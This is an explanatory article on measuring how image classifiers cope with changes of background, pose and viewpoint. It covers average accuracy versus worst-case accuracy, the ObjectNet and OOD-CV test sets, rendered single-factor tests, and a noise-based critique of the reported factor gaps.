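# Measuring how vision models cope with changes of background, pose and viewpoint: average accuracy and worst-case search

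## Average error and worst-case error over the ways an object can be seen

Image classification means assigning a picture to one category, such as "teapot" or "school bus", from a fixed list. A classifier learns to do this from labelled examples. Researchers then run it on other labelled pictures, the test set, and count the share of correct answers. In the 2010s the standard benchmark was ImageNet, a large collection of photographs from the web, together with its yearly competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the competition, which used 1,000 categories, about 1.2 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers gathered candidate images from Flickr and image search engines and paid crowd workers to confirm that each picture showed its category. When the organisers checked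 1,500 test images by hand, they found five wrong labels.

A score on such a test set measures how often a classifier is right about the kind of photograph people put online. This is narrower than recognising objects in general, because people choose what they share. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) point out in *ObjectNet* that ImageNet mostly shows objects on typical backgrounds, in few rotations and from few angles. Hardly anyone posts a picture, taken from above, of a chair lying on its side in a bathroom, but a classifier that can recognise chairs should recognise that one too.

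An object's scene parameters are the numbers that determine how it appears in an image: camera position and angle, the object's pose (its own rotation and position), its size, the lighting and the background. The viewpoint is the camera's position and direction relative to the object. The number of parameters depends on what a study varies. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses six, three for rotating the camera and three for moving it. *Identifying Model Weakness with Adversarial Examiner* (Shu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) uses twelve, eight of which describe the lighting. In the notation used here, o is an object, v is one setting of the scene parameters, and R(o, v) is the resulting image. R is usually a renderer, a program that generates the image from o and v, but a person with a camera can also produce it.

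Training images come from a distribution in which some kinds of picture are common and others are rare or absent. If the test images come from a different distribution, the change is called a distribution shift, and the test images are called out-of-distribution. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) separates natural shifts, which use unmodified photographs, from synthetic ones, in which researchers alter existing images. All 78 ordinary ImageNet classifiers in the study did worse under even a mild natural shift, from the original ImageNet test set to ImageNetV2, a later attempt to reproduce it.

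### The two scores

Let c(o, v) equal 1 if the classifier gives R(o, v) the correct label and 0 if it does not. Let q be a fixed distribution over scene parameters, and V a set of allowed settings. Then:

Average accuracy = E[ c(o, v) ], with o drawn from the objects of interest and v drawn from q.

Worst-case accuracy = E[ min over v in V of c(o, v) ], with o drawn from the same objects.

E is the expectation, the mean over infinitely many draws. Since c is always 0 or 1, an object's minimum is 1 if the classifier is right at every setting in V and 0 otherwise. Worst-case accuracy is therefore the share of objects that the classifier gets right at every setting in V. It cannot exceed average accuracy if every setting that q can produce lies in V.

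Shu and colleagues write their score in this form, with a loss in place of c and therefore a maximum in place of the minimum. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) also defines a stricter quantity, the highest loss over every possible input. With right-or-wrong scoring, one misclassified image of one object would reduce a classifier's score to zero on this stricter measure, and nearly all classifiers would tie. Keeping the expectation over objects on the outside avoids this problem.

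Both scores depend on the evaluator's choices as well as on the classifier. The average depends on q, which can legitimately weight all camera angles equally or weight them by how often people hold their phones at each angle, and these two choices give different averages. The worst case depends on V, and enlarging V can lower worst-case accuracy but never raise it. Shu and colleagues require that a person would still label the object correctly at every setting in V, since otherwise a search could count as successful by showing a mug in light too dim for anyone to recognize it.

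In practice, researchers measure average and worst-case accuracy with different procedures. For average accuracy they use curated variation, in which they plan the set of images (so many rotations, so many rooms) before testing any model, then photograph or render them. Every model therefore receives the same images. To estimate worst-case accuracy they use an adversarial search, in which the model's own answers determine which v to try next, so each model gets its own images. The planned test takes the mean over the images, so a wrong answer on one image lowers the score only by that image's share. The search takes the minimum for each object, so one wrong answer is enough to count the whole object as a failure. Shu and colleagues compare the planned test to a standardised exam and the search to an interview, in which the examiner may dwell on whatever the candidate seems unsure of.

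These choices usually go together, but they don't have to. Taori and colleagues include two video collections in which the frames are the same for every classifier, but each clip's score comes from that classifier's worst frame within a 20-frame neighbourhood. This score is a minimum over a fixed set of frames, with no further search. They also include ImageNet-A, a set of labelled photographs chosen from a larger download because one network, ResNet-50, got them wrong. Other models are scored by their mean accuracy on those same photographs. ImageNet-A comes close to what later sections call a frozen adversarial set, meaning images found by searching against one model, then saved and used to test others. A mean over such a set is an average accuracy under an unusual q, not the worst case for the other models, which may fail on different images.

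Most research on adversarial search concerns adding small noise to pixels rather than changing the scene. The attacker starts from a photograph x and looks for a pattern δ, too faint for people to notice, that makes the classifier mislabel x + δ. A search over scene parameters handles far fewer numbers, a dozen or so compared with the roughly 150,000 values in an image of 224 by 224 pixels. But turning the camera by a few degrees changes many of those values by much more than any noise limit would allow, and the result is still a picture that a camera could take. Shu and colleagues observe that pixel attacks stay close to δ = 0 because it is a natural starting point, whereas scene parameters have no such zero, so their own search starts from the whole of V. Some other scene searches do start near one correctly classified view. Measuring robustness to pixel noise can't replace measuring robustness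 to scene changes, or the reverse. Across 204 classifiers, Taori and colleagues found that robustness to synthetic changes, including pixel noise, at most weakly predicted robustness to natural shifts.

### Distribution shift and search are independent

Whether test images come from the training distribution is separate from whether a plan or a search is used to pick them, and all four combinations exist. A search is therefore not necessarily an extreme kind of distribution shift, and the worst view of an object may be an ordinary one.

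| | Inside the training distribution | Outside the training distribution |
|---|---|---|
| **Plan fixed in advance** | Ordinary test set: the ImageNet challenge (Russakovsky and colleagues) | Shifted test set: ObjectNet (Barbu and colleagues) |
| **Search against the model** | Search among familiar settings: CMA-Search (Madan and colleagues) | Search among unfamiliar settings: GMVFool (Ruan and colleagues) |

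ObjectNet, in the top row, consists of photographs of household objects that crowd workers placed in randomly assigned rooms and rotations, seen from randomly assigned viewpoints. GMVFool, at the bottom right, is a successor to ViewFool. It searches camera positions around 3D reconstructions of objects for views that ImageNet classifiers get wrong.

The bottom left cell is the surprising one. In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) rendered about half a million training images with camera and light settings drawn from a known uniform distribution, so they could tell exactly which settings were inside it. For 71% of the images that one network had classified correctly, their CMA-Search found a nearby error without leaving that distribution. Unfamiliar views cannot explain those errors, because the training data covered the same range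 of settings.

The line between the columns is clear only when researchers generate the training data themselves, because nobody can write down the distribution of photographs on the web. Madan and colleagues acknowledge this, calling their additional trial on ImageNet pictures only approximately in-distribution. For classifiers trained on web photographs, placing a view in the right-hand column relies on a judgement that it is rare, which is reasonable for a school bus seen from underneath.

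### An object that fails at 2% of viewpoints

Suppose a classifier recognises a certain kettle from 98% of viewpoints and gets it wrong from the other 2%. Its average accuracy on this kettle is 98%, but its worst-case accuracy is 0, because it gets at least one viewpoint wrong.

If 1,000 objects all behave like the kettle, the classifier's average accuracy over them is 98% and its worst-case accuracy is 0%. In a second collection, the classifier gets 980 objects right from every side and 20 wrong from every side, so its average and worst-case accuracy are both 98%. The mean over all images is the same for both collections, although the difference between them matters to anyone who has to rely on the classifier.

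Testing many random views and keeping the worst can miss a small failing region. With 50 independent random views of the kettle, the chance that at least one falls in the failing 2% is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%, so more than a third of such trials would find no failure. A 95% chance of finding one requires 149 views. If the failing region covers 0.1% of viewpoints instead of 2%, 50 views find it only about 5% of the time, and a 95% chance requires roughly 3,000 views per object.

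This calculation depends only on the size of the failing region, but that region can shrink as scene parameters are added, because a failure may require several of them to take particular values at once. An error that occurs only when each of five independent parameters lies within a particular tenth of its range fills one hundred-thousandth of the space. Searching a complete grid is also impractical. One version of the search by Shu and colleagues left nine parameters free and divided each into 100 steps, which makes 10^18 combinations per object. *Deep Nets* (2018) calls this growth a "combinatorial explosion" and argues that it prevents any finite dataset from covering rare failures, except in fields such as medical imaging, where the surroundings of an organ hardly vary.

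It is debatable whether a classifier that fails on 2% of the changes to an object should score zero for that object. Shu and colleagues imagine a driving test with a million ordinary road images and one image of a baby in front of the car. A system that always drives on gets an almost perfect average, so the minimum is clearly the better guide here. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) objects that an adversary who inspects every possible change may be too strong and unnatural, and works instead with the fraction of changes on which a classifier errs. For an object o, with v drawn from q, this fraction is p(o). Average accuracy is then 1 minus the mean of p(o). Worst-case accuracy is the share of objects with p(o) = 0, provided that q covers V and leaving aside failures so isolated that q gives them no weight. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022)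 proposes a compromise that tolerates errors on a small proportion of changes. The kettle passes with a tolerance of 2% and fails with 1%. This compromise suits a photo album better than a car, and the choice of tolerance has to be justified in both cases.

### Why a search bounds from above and a proof from below

Average accuracy is easy to estimate. Uesato and colleagues note that the mean loss on a test set is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss. It may be too high or too low by chance, and using more images reduces the error.

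Unlike estimates of average accuracy, a search's estimate of worst-case accuracy can only err by being too high. The search tries only some of the settings in V, so the minimum of c over those settings is at least the minimum over all of V. If the search finds a failure, the model's worst-case result on that object is known. If it finds none, either no failure exists or the search missed it. The share of objects for which the search finds no failure is therefore an upper bound on worst-case accuracy for the objects tested.

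The bound can be very loose. Uesato and colleagues re-tested five published defences against pixel noise with stronger attacks, and accuracy fell to 1% or less for three of them. One of these, a filter meant to clean the noise out of images, had scored 75% in its original evaluation because the attack used there was weak. The same problem arises with scene parameters. Shu and colleagues ran two different searches against the same network, a ResNet34, for 500 steps each, and recorded the mean probability that the network gave to the correct category. A search based on Bayesian optimisation lowered it to 45.55%, while one based on reinforcement learning lowered it to 13.13%. Running only the first would have made the network look considerably more robust. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes finding the worst change as a nonconvex problem, which is part of the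 difficulty. A search can settle on a setting that is worse than its neighbours but still far from the worst in V.

A proof can establish that no setting in V changes the classifier's answer for a given object. The share of objects that have such a proof and are classified correctly is a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile? (2023)* states the corresponding theorem for pixel noise, and adds that accuracy under a fixed set of attacks guarantees nothing beyond those attacks. The lower bound can be below the true worst-case accuracy. Computing the exact worst case is intractable even for pixel noise, so *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) computes an upper bound on the worst-case loss instead. When this upper bound is too high to be useful, the object has no proof, even if the classifier would never err on it.

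Suppose a search finds failures for 700 of 1,000 objects and a proof rules out failures for 120 of the others. Worst-case accuracy then lies between 12% and 30%, with 180 objects undecided. A better search can lower the upper bound, and a tighter proof can raise the lower bound. Some proofs, including the smoothing certificates used for viewpoint changes, hold only with a stated confidence, and so does any lower bound based on them. Both bounds must also refer to the same V, because a proof for camera turns of up to ten degrees gives no lower bound on worst-case accuracy over the full circle.

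## Photographed test sets that control background, rotation and viewpoint

Barbu and colleagues had people stage the photographs for ObjectNet because they suspected that classifiers score well on web photographs partly by using clues other than the object, such as the background. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) tested 35 models on pictures that showed only a background, and every model still picked the missing object's category more often than chance (0.1% for a single guess among 1,000 categories). If the kettles in a test set nearly always stand in kitchens, a high score could come from recognising kitchens rather than kettles. Putting each object in a randomly chosen room removes this link between object and background.

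### How workers took the ObjectNet photographs

Barbu and colleagues started from a list of 420 common household objects. They removed 55 for reasons such as being hard to move (beds), being unsafe to handle (fire alarms) or having a name that people interpret differently (armbands). They removed another 52, such as golf clubs, because too few homes have them. The remaining 313 became ObjectNet's categories, and 113 of these overlap with ImageNet's.

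Workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, took the photographs. Each worker chose an object from a list of ten, or asked for ten others, and the software offered rarer objects more often to keep the categories similar in size. The worker's phone then showed a box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, and an animation turned the box from a familiar position to the required one. The worker took the object to the assigned room, turned it to match the box, which stayed overlaid on the camera image, and photographed it from the assigned angle. Workers saw no example picture of the object, because one would have steered them towards a particular kind of chair or kettle.

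The software chose the three scene parameters at random:

- the background, from four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom, washroom);
- the viewpoint, from three camera angles (from above, at 45 degrees, from the side);
- the object's rotation, from 50 directions spread evenly over a sphere, with directions close to the equator or the poles moved onto them.

This plan has 4 × 3 × 50 = 600 combinations for each category, but a category has only about 160 images on average. Most combinations are therefore missing from any given category, so ObjectNet is much better suited to measuring average accuracy than accuracy on a particular view.

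5,982 workers sent in 95,824 images. Barbu and colleagues checked every image by hand and kept 50,000. In 23% of the images, the worker had photographed a picture on a screen instead of a real object. Workers at shared sites, where the same background appeared repeatedly, sent in 20%, and a further 10% showed the wrong room, a face or private information. The checkers had instructions to reject an image only if it clearly broke the rules, so that they would not remove images of objects that people find hard to recognise.

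The photographs follow the plan only approximately. Workers could match a rotation to within about 20 degrees, and some objects are hard to balance on a corner, so an object's rotation still depends somewhat on what the object is. The software did not control lighting, clutter or where in the room the object stood. One of the paper's reviewers for the NeurIPS 2019 conference pointed out, in a published review, that the method adds biases of its own, because workers had to hold some objects in the air or prop them up in unnatural positions. ObjectNet contains only movable indoor objects that are neither very large nor very small, so it leaves out the school buses and fire engines common in research on adversarial search.

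ObjectNet has no training set, and its licence forbids using its images to adjust a model's parameters. Every image has a one-pixel red border, which makes it possible to trace images that turn up in training data. Users must remove the border just before testing.

### The drop of 40 to 45 points

Barbu and colleagues tested six networks trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5L (2018), on the 113 categories that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. Accuracy was 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet's own pictures of those categories. The drop was about the same for top-1 accuracy, which counts only the model's first guess, and top-5 accuracy, which accepts the right label anywhere in the first five guesses. ResNet-152, a widely used network, had a top-1 accuracy of 29% on ObjectNet. It got 60 to 80% of the plungers, safety pins and drills right, but under 5% of the French presses,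 pitchers and plates. Newer networks did better on both test sets, but the gap between the two scores hardly changed.

Barbu and colleagues tested whether ObjectNet is hard simply because its images look different from those the models were trained on, in which case a little training on them should remove the difficulty. They made one exception to their rule against training on ObjectNet and retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on its images. On the shared categories, top-1 accuracy rose from 29% to 39% with 8 images per class, to 45% with 16 and to 50% with 64. On all 313 categories it reached 23%, 28% and 31%. In an earlier survey of 11 other datasets, 8 images per class had raised accuracy by about 37 points. Barbu and colleagues conclude from this contrast that the controls make ObjectNet hard, not the look of its images.

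The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. The retraining images had both the phone-camera look and the odd rotations, so the gain could come from getting used to either. Retraining only the last layer also leaves the network's features unchanged, which limits what the network could have learned about unfamiliar rotations. And the gain was not negligible, since 21 points is about half of the original drop.

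Barbu and colleagues report a preliminary human accuracy of about 95% on ObjectNet, based on seven annotators. The images that annotators consistently got wrong usually showed an unusual example of the category or an angle that hid the object's shape. But the annotators had to say which objects were present in the scene, while a classifier must name one particular object with its first guess. If the label is "vase", a person who lists a lamp, a table and a vase is right, but a classifier that answers "lamp" is wrong. The 95% figure therefore shows that most ObjectNet images contain enough information for recognition, but it is not a ceiling for top-1 accuracy. Tests with limited viewing time give a better comparison.

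### How much of the factor gaps is noise

ObjectNet records the assigned room, rotation and camera angle for every image, so researchers should be able to tell which of them causes the errors. Barbu and colleagues report that ResNet-152's accuracy differs between the best and worst settings by 15 points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. They conclude that these factors account for much of the drop in accuracy.

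However, they ranked the settings separately within each class before averaging. If the network does best on plungers in the bedroom and on drills in the kitchen, both of those scores go into the first bar of the chart, and each class's score in its worst room goes into the last bar. Even if rooms made no difference, the four measured accuracies would vary by chance, so this procedure would still produce a gap. Averaging over many classes does not shrink the gap, because every class contributes one in the same direction.

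How large would the gap be from noise alone? The following estimate does not come from Barbu and colleagues or from their critics. It is back-of-envelope arithmetic, and it assumes that every class has a true accuracy of 29% in every setting, that images are independent, and that a class's images are spread evenly over the settings. Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, counted 18,574 images in the 113 shared categories, or 164.4 per category, which makes about 41 per category and room. The standard error of an accuracy measured on 41 images is

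√(0.29 × 0.71 / 41) ≈ 0.071, or about 7 points.

The expected gap between the highest and lowest of four independent draws from a normal distribution is 2.06 standard errors, which is 14.6 points here. For three draws it is 1.69 standard errors. Rotation has too few images per setting for the normal approximation, so its entry in the table comes from the binomial distribution with three images.

| Factor | Settings | Images per class and setting | Standard error (points) | Gap expected from noise (points) | Gap reported (points) |
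|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 4 | 41 | 7.1 | 14.6 | 15 |
| Viewpoint | 3 | 55 | 6.1 | 10.4 | 15 |
| Rotation | 50 | 3 | 25 | about 90 | 20 |

Noise alone would produce almost all of the reported gap for background, but only part of the gap for viewpoint. Noise and real differences combine roughly as the square root of the sum of their squares, so a reported gap of 15 points between the best and worst camera angle would fit a real difference of about 11 points.

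The 20-point gap in the rotation row cannot be the difference between the best and worst of 50 separately ranked rotations. With three images per rotation, nearly every class will have some rotation at 0% and most will have one at 100%. Barbu and colleagues presumably grouped the rotations, but even five groups of 33 images each would give a gap of about 18 points by chance.

These estimates are somewhat too high because they assume that all classes are equally hard. Measured accuracies fluctuate less when the true accuracy is near 0 or 100%, and accuracy on ObjectNet's classes ranges from under 5% to 80%. If class accuracies have a standard deviation of 20 points around their mean of 29%, the gaps expected from noise fall to about 13 points for background and 9 for viewpoint. But one worker's pictures come from the same home and phone, so they are not really independent, which makes the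 noise larger.

A second claim has the same problem. Barbu and colleagues write that accuracy mostly returns to its ImageNet level if one keeps only the better-performing settings. A NeurIPS reviewer called this result crucial because it seemed to rule out other causes, such as lighting. None of the three published reviews mentions that the settings were ranked by performance. But picking each class's best room after seeing the results adds about 7 points by chance alone, and picking its best camera angle adds about 5.

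Either of two changes would repair the analysis. The first is to choose the best and worst room for each class using half of the images, then measure the gap on the other half. The second is to compare the kitchen with the bedroom over all classes together. Each room would then have about 4,600 images, and noise would produce a gap of only 1.4 points. But if pans are easier to recognize in kitchens and pillows in bedrooms, the two effects cancel in this second comparison, which may be why Barbu and colleagues avoided it.

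The calculation removes the evidence for how much background, rotation and viewpoint each contribute to the drop on ObjectNet. It does not affect the overall drop, which is a difference between two means. With 18,574 images, the standard error of the ObjectNet score is about 0.3 points. Tests with rendered images, which change one factor at a time, still confirm that all three matter.

### Cropping the object recovers part of the loss

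Borji raises a different objection, that ImageNet pictures typically show one object from close up, while ObjectNet pictures show part of a room, often with several objects in it. A classifier that correctly recognises an object other than the labelled one is marked wrong. Top-5 accuracy only partly solves this, because all five guesses may name other objects in the picture. In *ObjectNet Dataset*, an earlier version of the analysis, Borji (2020) admits that he had not counted the objects, so the greater clutter was an impression. Barbu and colleagues, by contrast, describe their images as well centred, rarely occluded and often not particularly cluttered.

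To test the idea, Borji drew a box around the labelled object in each of the 18,574 images and gave six ImageNet networks only what was inside the box. Accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher than the figures published by Barbu and colleagues. Borji also ran the whole images through his own code, since the original code was not available, and accuracy with the boxes was 20 to 30 points higher than those results. This second gain is larger partly because his whole-image scores were lower than the published ones. They may have been lower because he did not average over several altered copies of each test image. The gain was largest for bananas, from 26.9% correct in whole images to 70.3% in boxes. Borji agrees that ObjectNet is much harder than ImageNet. Even after adding a generous 30 points to the published scores, he finds that they remain at least 15 points below ImageNet accuracy.

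Later networks gained less from the boxes. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) reused Borji's boxes to test a family of large residual networks. For the largest one, cropping to the boxes raised top-1 accuracy by 5 to 6 points, for example from 36.0% to 41.6% after training on the standard ImageNet set. Those tests used a central crop of 480 by 480 pixels, which already removed some of the surroundings because ObjectNet's objects mostly stand near the centre. The higher resolution may also have helped with small objects. The benefit of a box depends on the network and on how the images are prepared, so the gain of 10 to 15 points does not apply to every test on ObjectNet.

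The recovered points also shouldn't all be counted as mistakes in the original test. A box gives the classifier the object's location and size, which a camera in a real kitchen doesn't provide. It also removes most of the background, one of the three things ObjectNet was built to vary. Some of the recovered accuracy probably reflects distraction by unfamiliar backgrounds, a real weakness, and some reflects pictures in which "lamp" was a fair answer. Labels for every object in each image would separate the two, but ObjectNet doesn't have them.

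While drawing the boxes, Borji also found pictures with wrong labels, among them a pillow, a skirt and a tray, and others he thought people would find extremely difficult. Some categories are hard to tell apart by name, such as bath towel and full-sized towel, or padlock and combination lock. He does not say how common these cases are, so it is unclear how far below 100% a perfect classifier would score.

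### OOD-CV: one labelled shift at a time

ObjectNet changes background, rotation and viewpoint together. In *OOD-CV*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2021) instead collected photographs that differ from the training images in only one respect: the object's shape, pose or texture, its context (the surroundings), or the weather. As their reference they used ten rigid categories, such as cars, chairs and trains, from PASCAL3D+, a collection of photographs annotated with each object's pose. They searched the web with pairs of words like "car+hotdog" and "motorbike+batman", then discarded by hand any picture that was unusual in more than one respect or in none. For pose and shape, they also divided the PASCAL3D+ photographs so that the poses and shapes in the test images did not occur in training. Three people then removed training images that looked too much like the test images.

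*OOD-CV-v2* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) enlarged the collection from 2,632 to 7,983 newly gathered images and added partial occlusion by pasting images of people, animals and plants over 40 to 60% of the object. In both versions, the classifiers were pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on 8,532 PASCAL3D+ images. They received the object already cropped, which avoids Borji's objection.

The table gives the top-1 accuracy of ResNet-50, with the loss relative to ordinary test images in brackets.

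| Test images | First version | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to training | 85.2% | 83.9% |
| Unusual shape | 73.2% (12.0) | 68.7% (15.2) |
| Unusual pose | 73.8% (11.4) | 76.1% (7.8) |
| Unusual texture | 76.2% (9.0) | 67.6% (16.3) |
| Unusual context | 78.7% (6.5) | 65.1% (18.8) |
| Unusual weather | 69.2% (16.0) | 71.5% (12.4) |
| Occlusion | not tested | 58.5% (25.4) |

Every shift lowers accuracy in both versions, but the order of the factors changes completely. Context was the least harmful factor in the first version, so Zhao and colleagues inferred that the classifier does not rely much on surroundings. In version 2 it was the most harmful apart from occlusion. The network is the same type in both, so most of the reversal presumably comes from the new photographs, some of which came from Chinese-language searches on Baidu. No common scale measures whether a car in a strange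 place is more unusual than a car on its side. A ranking of factors therefore depends on how strange the collected pictures happen to be, and neither ranking is evidence of which factor matters most in general.

Shifts also reduce accuracy more in combination. In version 2, an unusual pose lowers accuracy by 7.8 points and an unusual context by 18.8, but the two together lower it by 40.4, well above the sum of 26.6. ObjectNet's random plan often produces such combinations, which may help explain why its overall drop is so large. These combinations also make it impossible to divide that drop neatly between background and rotation.

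Both versions compare a convolutional network with a transformer. Convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 apply the same small filters across the whole image. Transformers cut the image into patches and learn which patches to combine, and some earlier studies had found them more robust. Zhao and colleagues trained ResNet-50 and a transformer of similar size, Swin-T, five times each. Swin-T was slightly better on ordinary test images, but unusual images lowered the accuracy of both networks by similar amounts. Zhao and colleagues conclude that transformers are no more robust to these shifts. The evidence is good for networks of this size trained on the same modest amount of data, but it covers only two networks and ten categories, and it doesn't include transformers trained on billions of web images.

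Training on artificially altered pictures helped with some changes but not others. In version 1, AugMix, which blends several distorted copies of each training image, raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 3.9 points for context, 5.9 for texture and 6.0 for weather, but accuracy on unusual shapes and poses fell slightly. Zhao and colleagues say this is probably because such methods alter colours and textures but do not show the object from a new side. In version 2 the gains were smaller, and accuracy for texture did not improve.

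### From 29% to 88% on ObjectNet

In *Big Transfer (BiT)*, more training data alone raised accuracy on ObjectNet by more than 22 points. The paper's largest network scored 36.0% after training on the standard ImageNet set, 47.0% after training on the larger ImageNet-21k, and 58.7% after training on JFT-300M, a private Google collection of about 300 million labelled images. The architecture was the same each time, a wide residual network similar in kind to ResNet-152. These results gave reason to doubt the view of Barbu and colleagues, who in 2019 expected more data to help only up to a point and suggested that the next large gain might need new kinds of network.

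The next gains came from models trained on images paired with text from the web. In contrastive training, one network turns images into lists of numbers and another does so for captions. Training moves each image's numbers closer to those of its own caption and further from those of other captions. To classify a photograph, the evaluator writes out the category names, and the model picks the name whose numbers are closest to those of the image. This is called zero-shot classification because the model has not been trained on labelled examples for the task. Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Encoder*, compared several such models on the 113 shared categories. Their own largest model scored highest, at 88.2%, though later models may have passed it.

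| Model | ObjectNet top-1 | Protocol | Training data | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 29% | ImageNet classifier, 113 categories | ImageNet, about 1.2 million images | Barbu and colleagues |
| BiT, largest | 36.0% | Central crop of resized image | ImageNet, about 1.2 million images | *Big Transfer (BiT)* |
| BiT, largest | 58.7% | Central crop of resized image | JFT-300M, about 300 million images | *Big Transfer (BiT)* |
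| BASIC | 82.3% | Zero-shot, 113 categories | 6.6 billion examples | Bolya and colleagues |
| CoCa | 82.7% | Zero-shot, 113 categories | 4.8 billion examples | Bolya and colleagues |
| LiT-22B | 87.6% | Zero-shot, 113 categories | 15 billion examples | Bolya and colleagues |
| SigLIP2-g-opt | 88.0% | Zero-shot, 113 categories | 10 billion examples | Bolya and colleagues |
| Perception Encoder, largest | 88.2% | Zero-shot, 113 categories | 5.4 billion image–text pairs and 22 million videos | Bolya and colleagues |
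| Perception Encoder, largest | 79.0% | Zero-shot, all 313 categories | The same | Bolya and colleagues |

Data alone cannot explain the later rows. The smallest Perception Encoder scored 71.9% after training that drew on the same 5.4 billion pairs as the largest, but it has about a twentieth of the image-network parameters and half the image resolution. The training recipe also mattered. When Bolya and colleagues added heavy random cropping, changes of brightness and colour, and mirror images, ObjectNet accuracy rose by 2.4 points, several times the gain they usually saw on ImageNet from a single change to the recipe.

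The first and last rows of the table also come from somewhat different tests. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) describes the protocol still standard for ImageNet classifiers, which uses about 18,500 images in 113 categories and counts an answer as correct if the first guess matches any ImageNet label that fits the object. These classifiers choose among 1,000 fixed categories, most of which are not in ObjectNet, while a zero-shot model chooses among whatever names the evaluator supplies. Moving from 113 to 313 categories lowers the largest Perception Encoder's score by 9.2 points, although the wider test also adds new images. Even so, no plausible difference in protocol accounts for a rise from 29% to 88%.

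It is less certain whether the rise in ObjectNet accuracy means that models cope better with changes of rotation and background. A collection of billions of web pictures contains many more chairs on their sides than ImageNet does, so ObjectNet's views may no longer be very different from these models' training images. Researchers study separately, under the name effective robustness, whether a model does better on ObjectNet than its ImageNet score would predict.

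Researchers have also begun to use ObjectNet while designing models. Bolya and colleagues chose their training recipe partly by its average score on six test sets, including ObjectNet. The licence permits this because nobody adjusts parameters on the images, but a recipe chosen using a test set will tend to score slightly higher on that set than on new photographs of the same kind. Barbu and colleagues foresaw the problem in 2019 and proposed collecting a new ObjectNet at regular intervals.

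## Rendered test sets that change one factor at a time

A photographer can hardly change just one thing about a scene. In ObjectNet, a kettle in a bedroom and a kettle in a kitchen came from different households, so the lighting, the phone camera and the clutter differed too. Zhao and colleagues chose photographs that were unusual in only one respect, but the car in the snow was still a different car from the one in the sun. *PUG* (Bordes, Shekhar and colleagues, 2023) describes a cleaner comparison, in which only the background changes. If a classifier recognises an elephant on a road but not the same elephant in a museum, the background caused the error.

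A renderer can make such pairs. The researcher loads a 3D model of an object, sets every scene parameter to a reference value, called the canonical value, and then moves one parameter while the others stay put. Write v* for the canonical setting and v*[k→x] for the same setting with factor k moved to the value x. The gap for factor k is

gap(k) = E[ c(o, v*[k→x]) ] − E[ c(o, v*) ],

with objects o and values x from a list fixed in advance. The first term is an average accuracy under a q that varies only factor k, and a gap of −20 means a loss of 20 points. Images are cheap once the objects exist: Bordes and colleagues needed about a second per image on one graphics processor, and about an hour for 200,000 images on 64 of them. The price is realism. A classifier that learned from photographs may fail on a rendered object for reasons that have nothing to do with the factor under test.

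### Five factors and 2,700 objects

The largest set of this kind comes from Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022), in *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*. They took 50 objects in each of 54 categories from 3D Warehouse, an online library of 3D models, and placed them in front of natural images of sky, water, cities, homes and grass. They varied five factors (pose, position, size, background and the colour of the light) in three ways:

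- one factor at a time, with 101 equally spaced values for each numerical factor and 25 backgrounds (1.1 million images);
- two factors at a time, with 11 values and 10 backgrounds (3.1 million);
- all five together, with 1,000 random combinations per object (2.7 million).

Four factors with 11 values each and 10 backgrounds give 146,410 possible combinations, and the random sample covers 0.7% of them for each object. Pose is a single number in this design, so its 101 values follow one line through the possible rotations and leave out most orientations.

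Ibrahim and colleagues first had to adapt the eleven pretrained networks to these 54 categories, and used two standard protocols to do so. In linear evaluation, the network's weights stay fixed and only a new linear classifier is trained to map the network's output features to categories. In fine-tuning, all the weights are trained. Under both protocols, the training images showed objects only at canonical settings. The test images showed new objects, both at canonical settings and with one factor varied. The table gives means over the eleven networks. Adding each gap to the mean canonical accuracy, which was 72.3% for linear evaluation and 82.7% for fine-tuning, gives the accuracy on varied images.

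| Factor varied | Gap, linear evaluation | Accuracy on varied images | Gap, fine-tuning | Accuracy on varied images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | −42.0 | 30.2% | −50.0 | 32.7% |
| Background | −26.2 | 46.1% | −22.1 | 60.6% |
| Size | −22.7 | 49.6% | −20.2 | 62.5% |
| Position | −5.8 | 66.5% | −6.4 | 76.4% |
| Lighting colour | −2.1 | 70.2% | −3.2 | 79.5% |

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning raises canonical accuracy but reduces robustness, since the mean gap over the five factors grows from 19.8 to 20.4 points. This increase is due to one network, MAE, a masked autoencoder that learns by reconstructing images. Under linear evaluation, MAE got only 21.1% of canonical images right, so it could not lose more than 21.1 points on any factor, and its mean gap was 7.2. Fine-tuning raised its canonical accuracy to 73.3% and its mean gap to 30.5. For the other ten networks, the mean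 gap shrinks with fine-tuning, from 21.0 to 19.4 points. Fine-tuned networks are also more accurate on varied images for every factor in the table. The evidence that fine-tuning reduces robustness is strongest for pose, where the gap grows by five points even without MAE.

The canonical accuracy also seems to rest on very few images. Most of the canonical accuracies in the paper's appendix are whole numbers of 54ths (85.19% is 46/54 and 90.74% is 49/54), which suggests one test image per category. If so, a single image changes a network's canonical accuracy by almost two points. That is too little to explain a gap of 40 or 50 points, but it makes differences of two or three points between networks hard to interpret.

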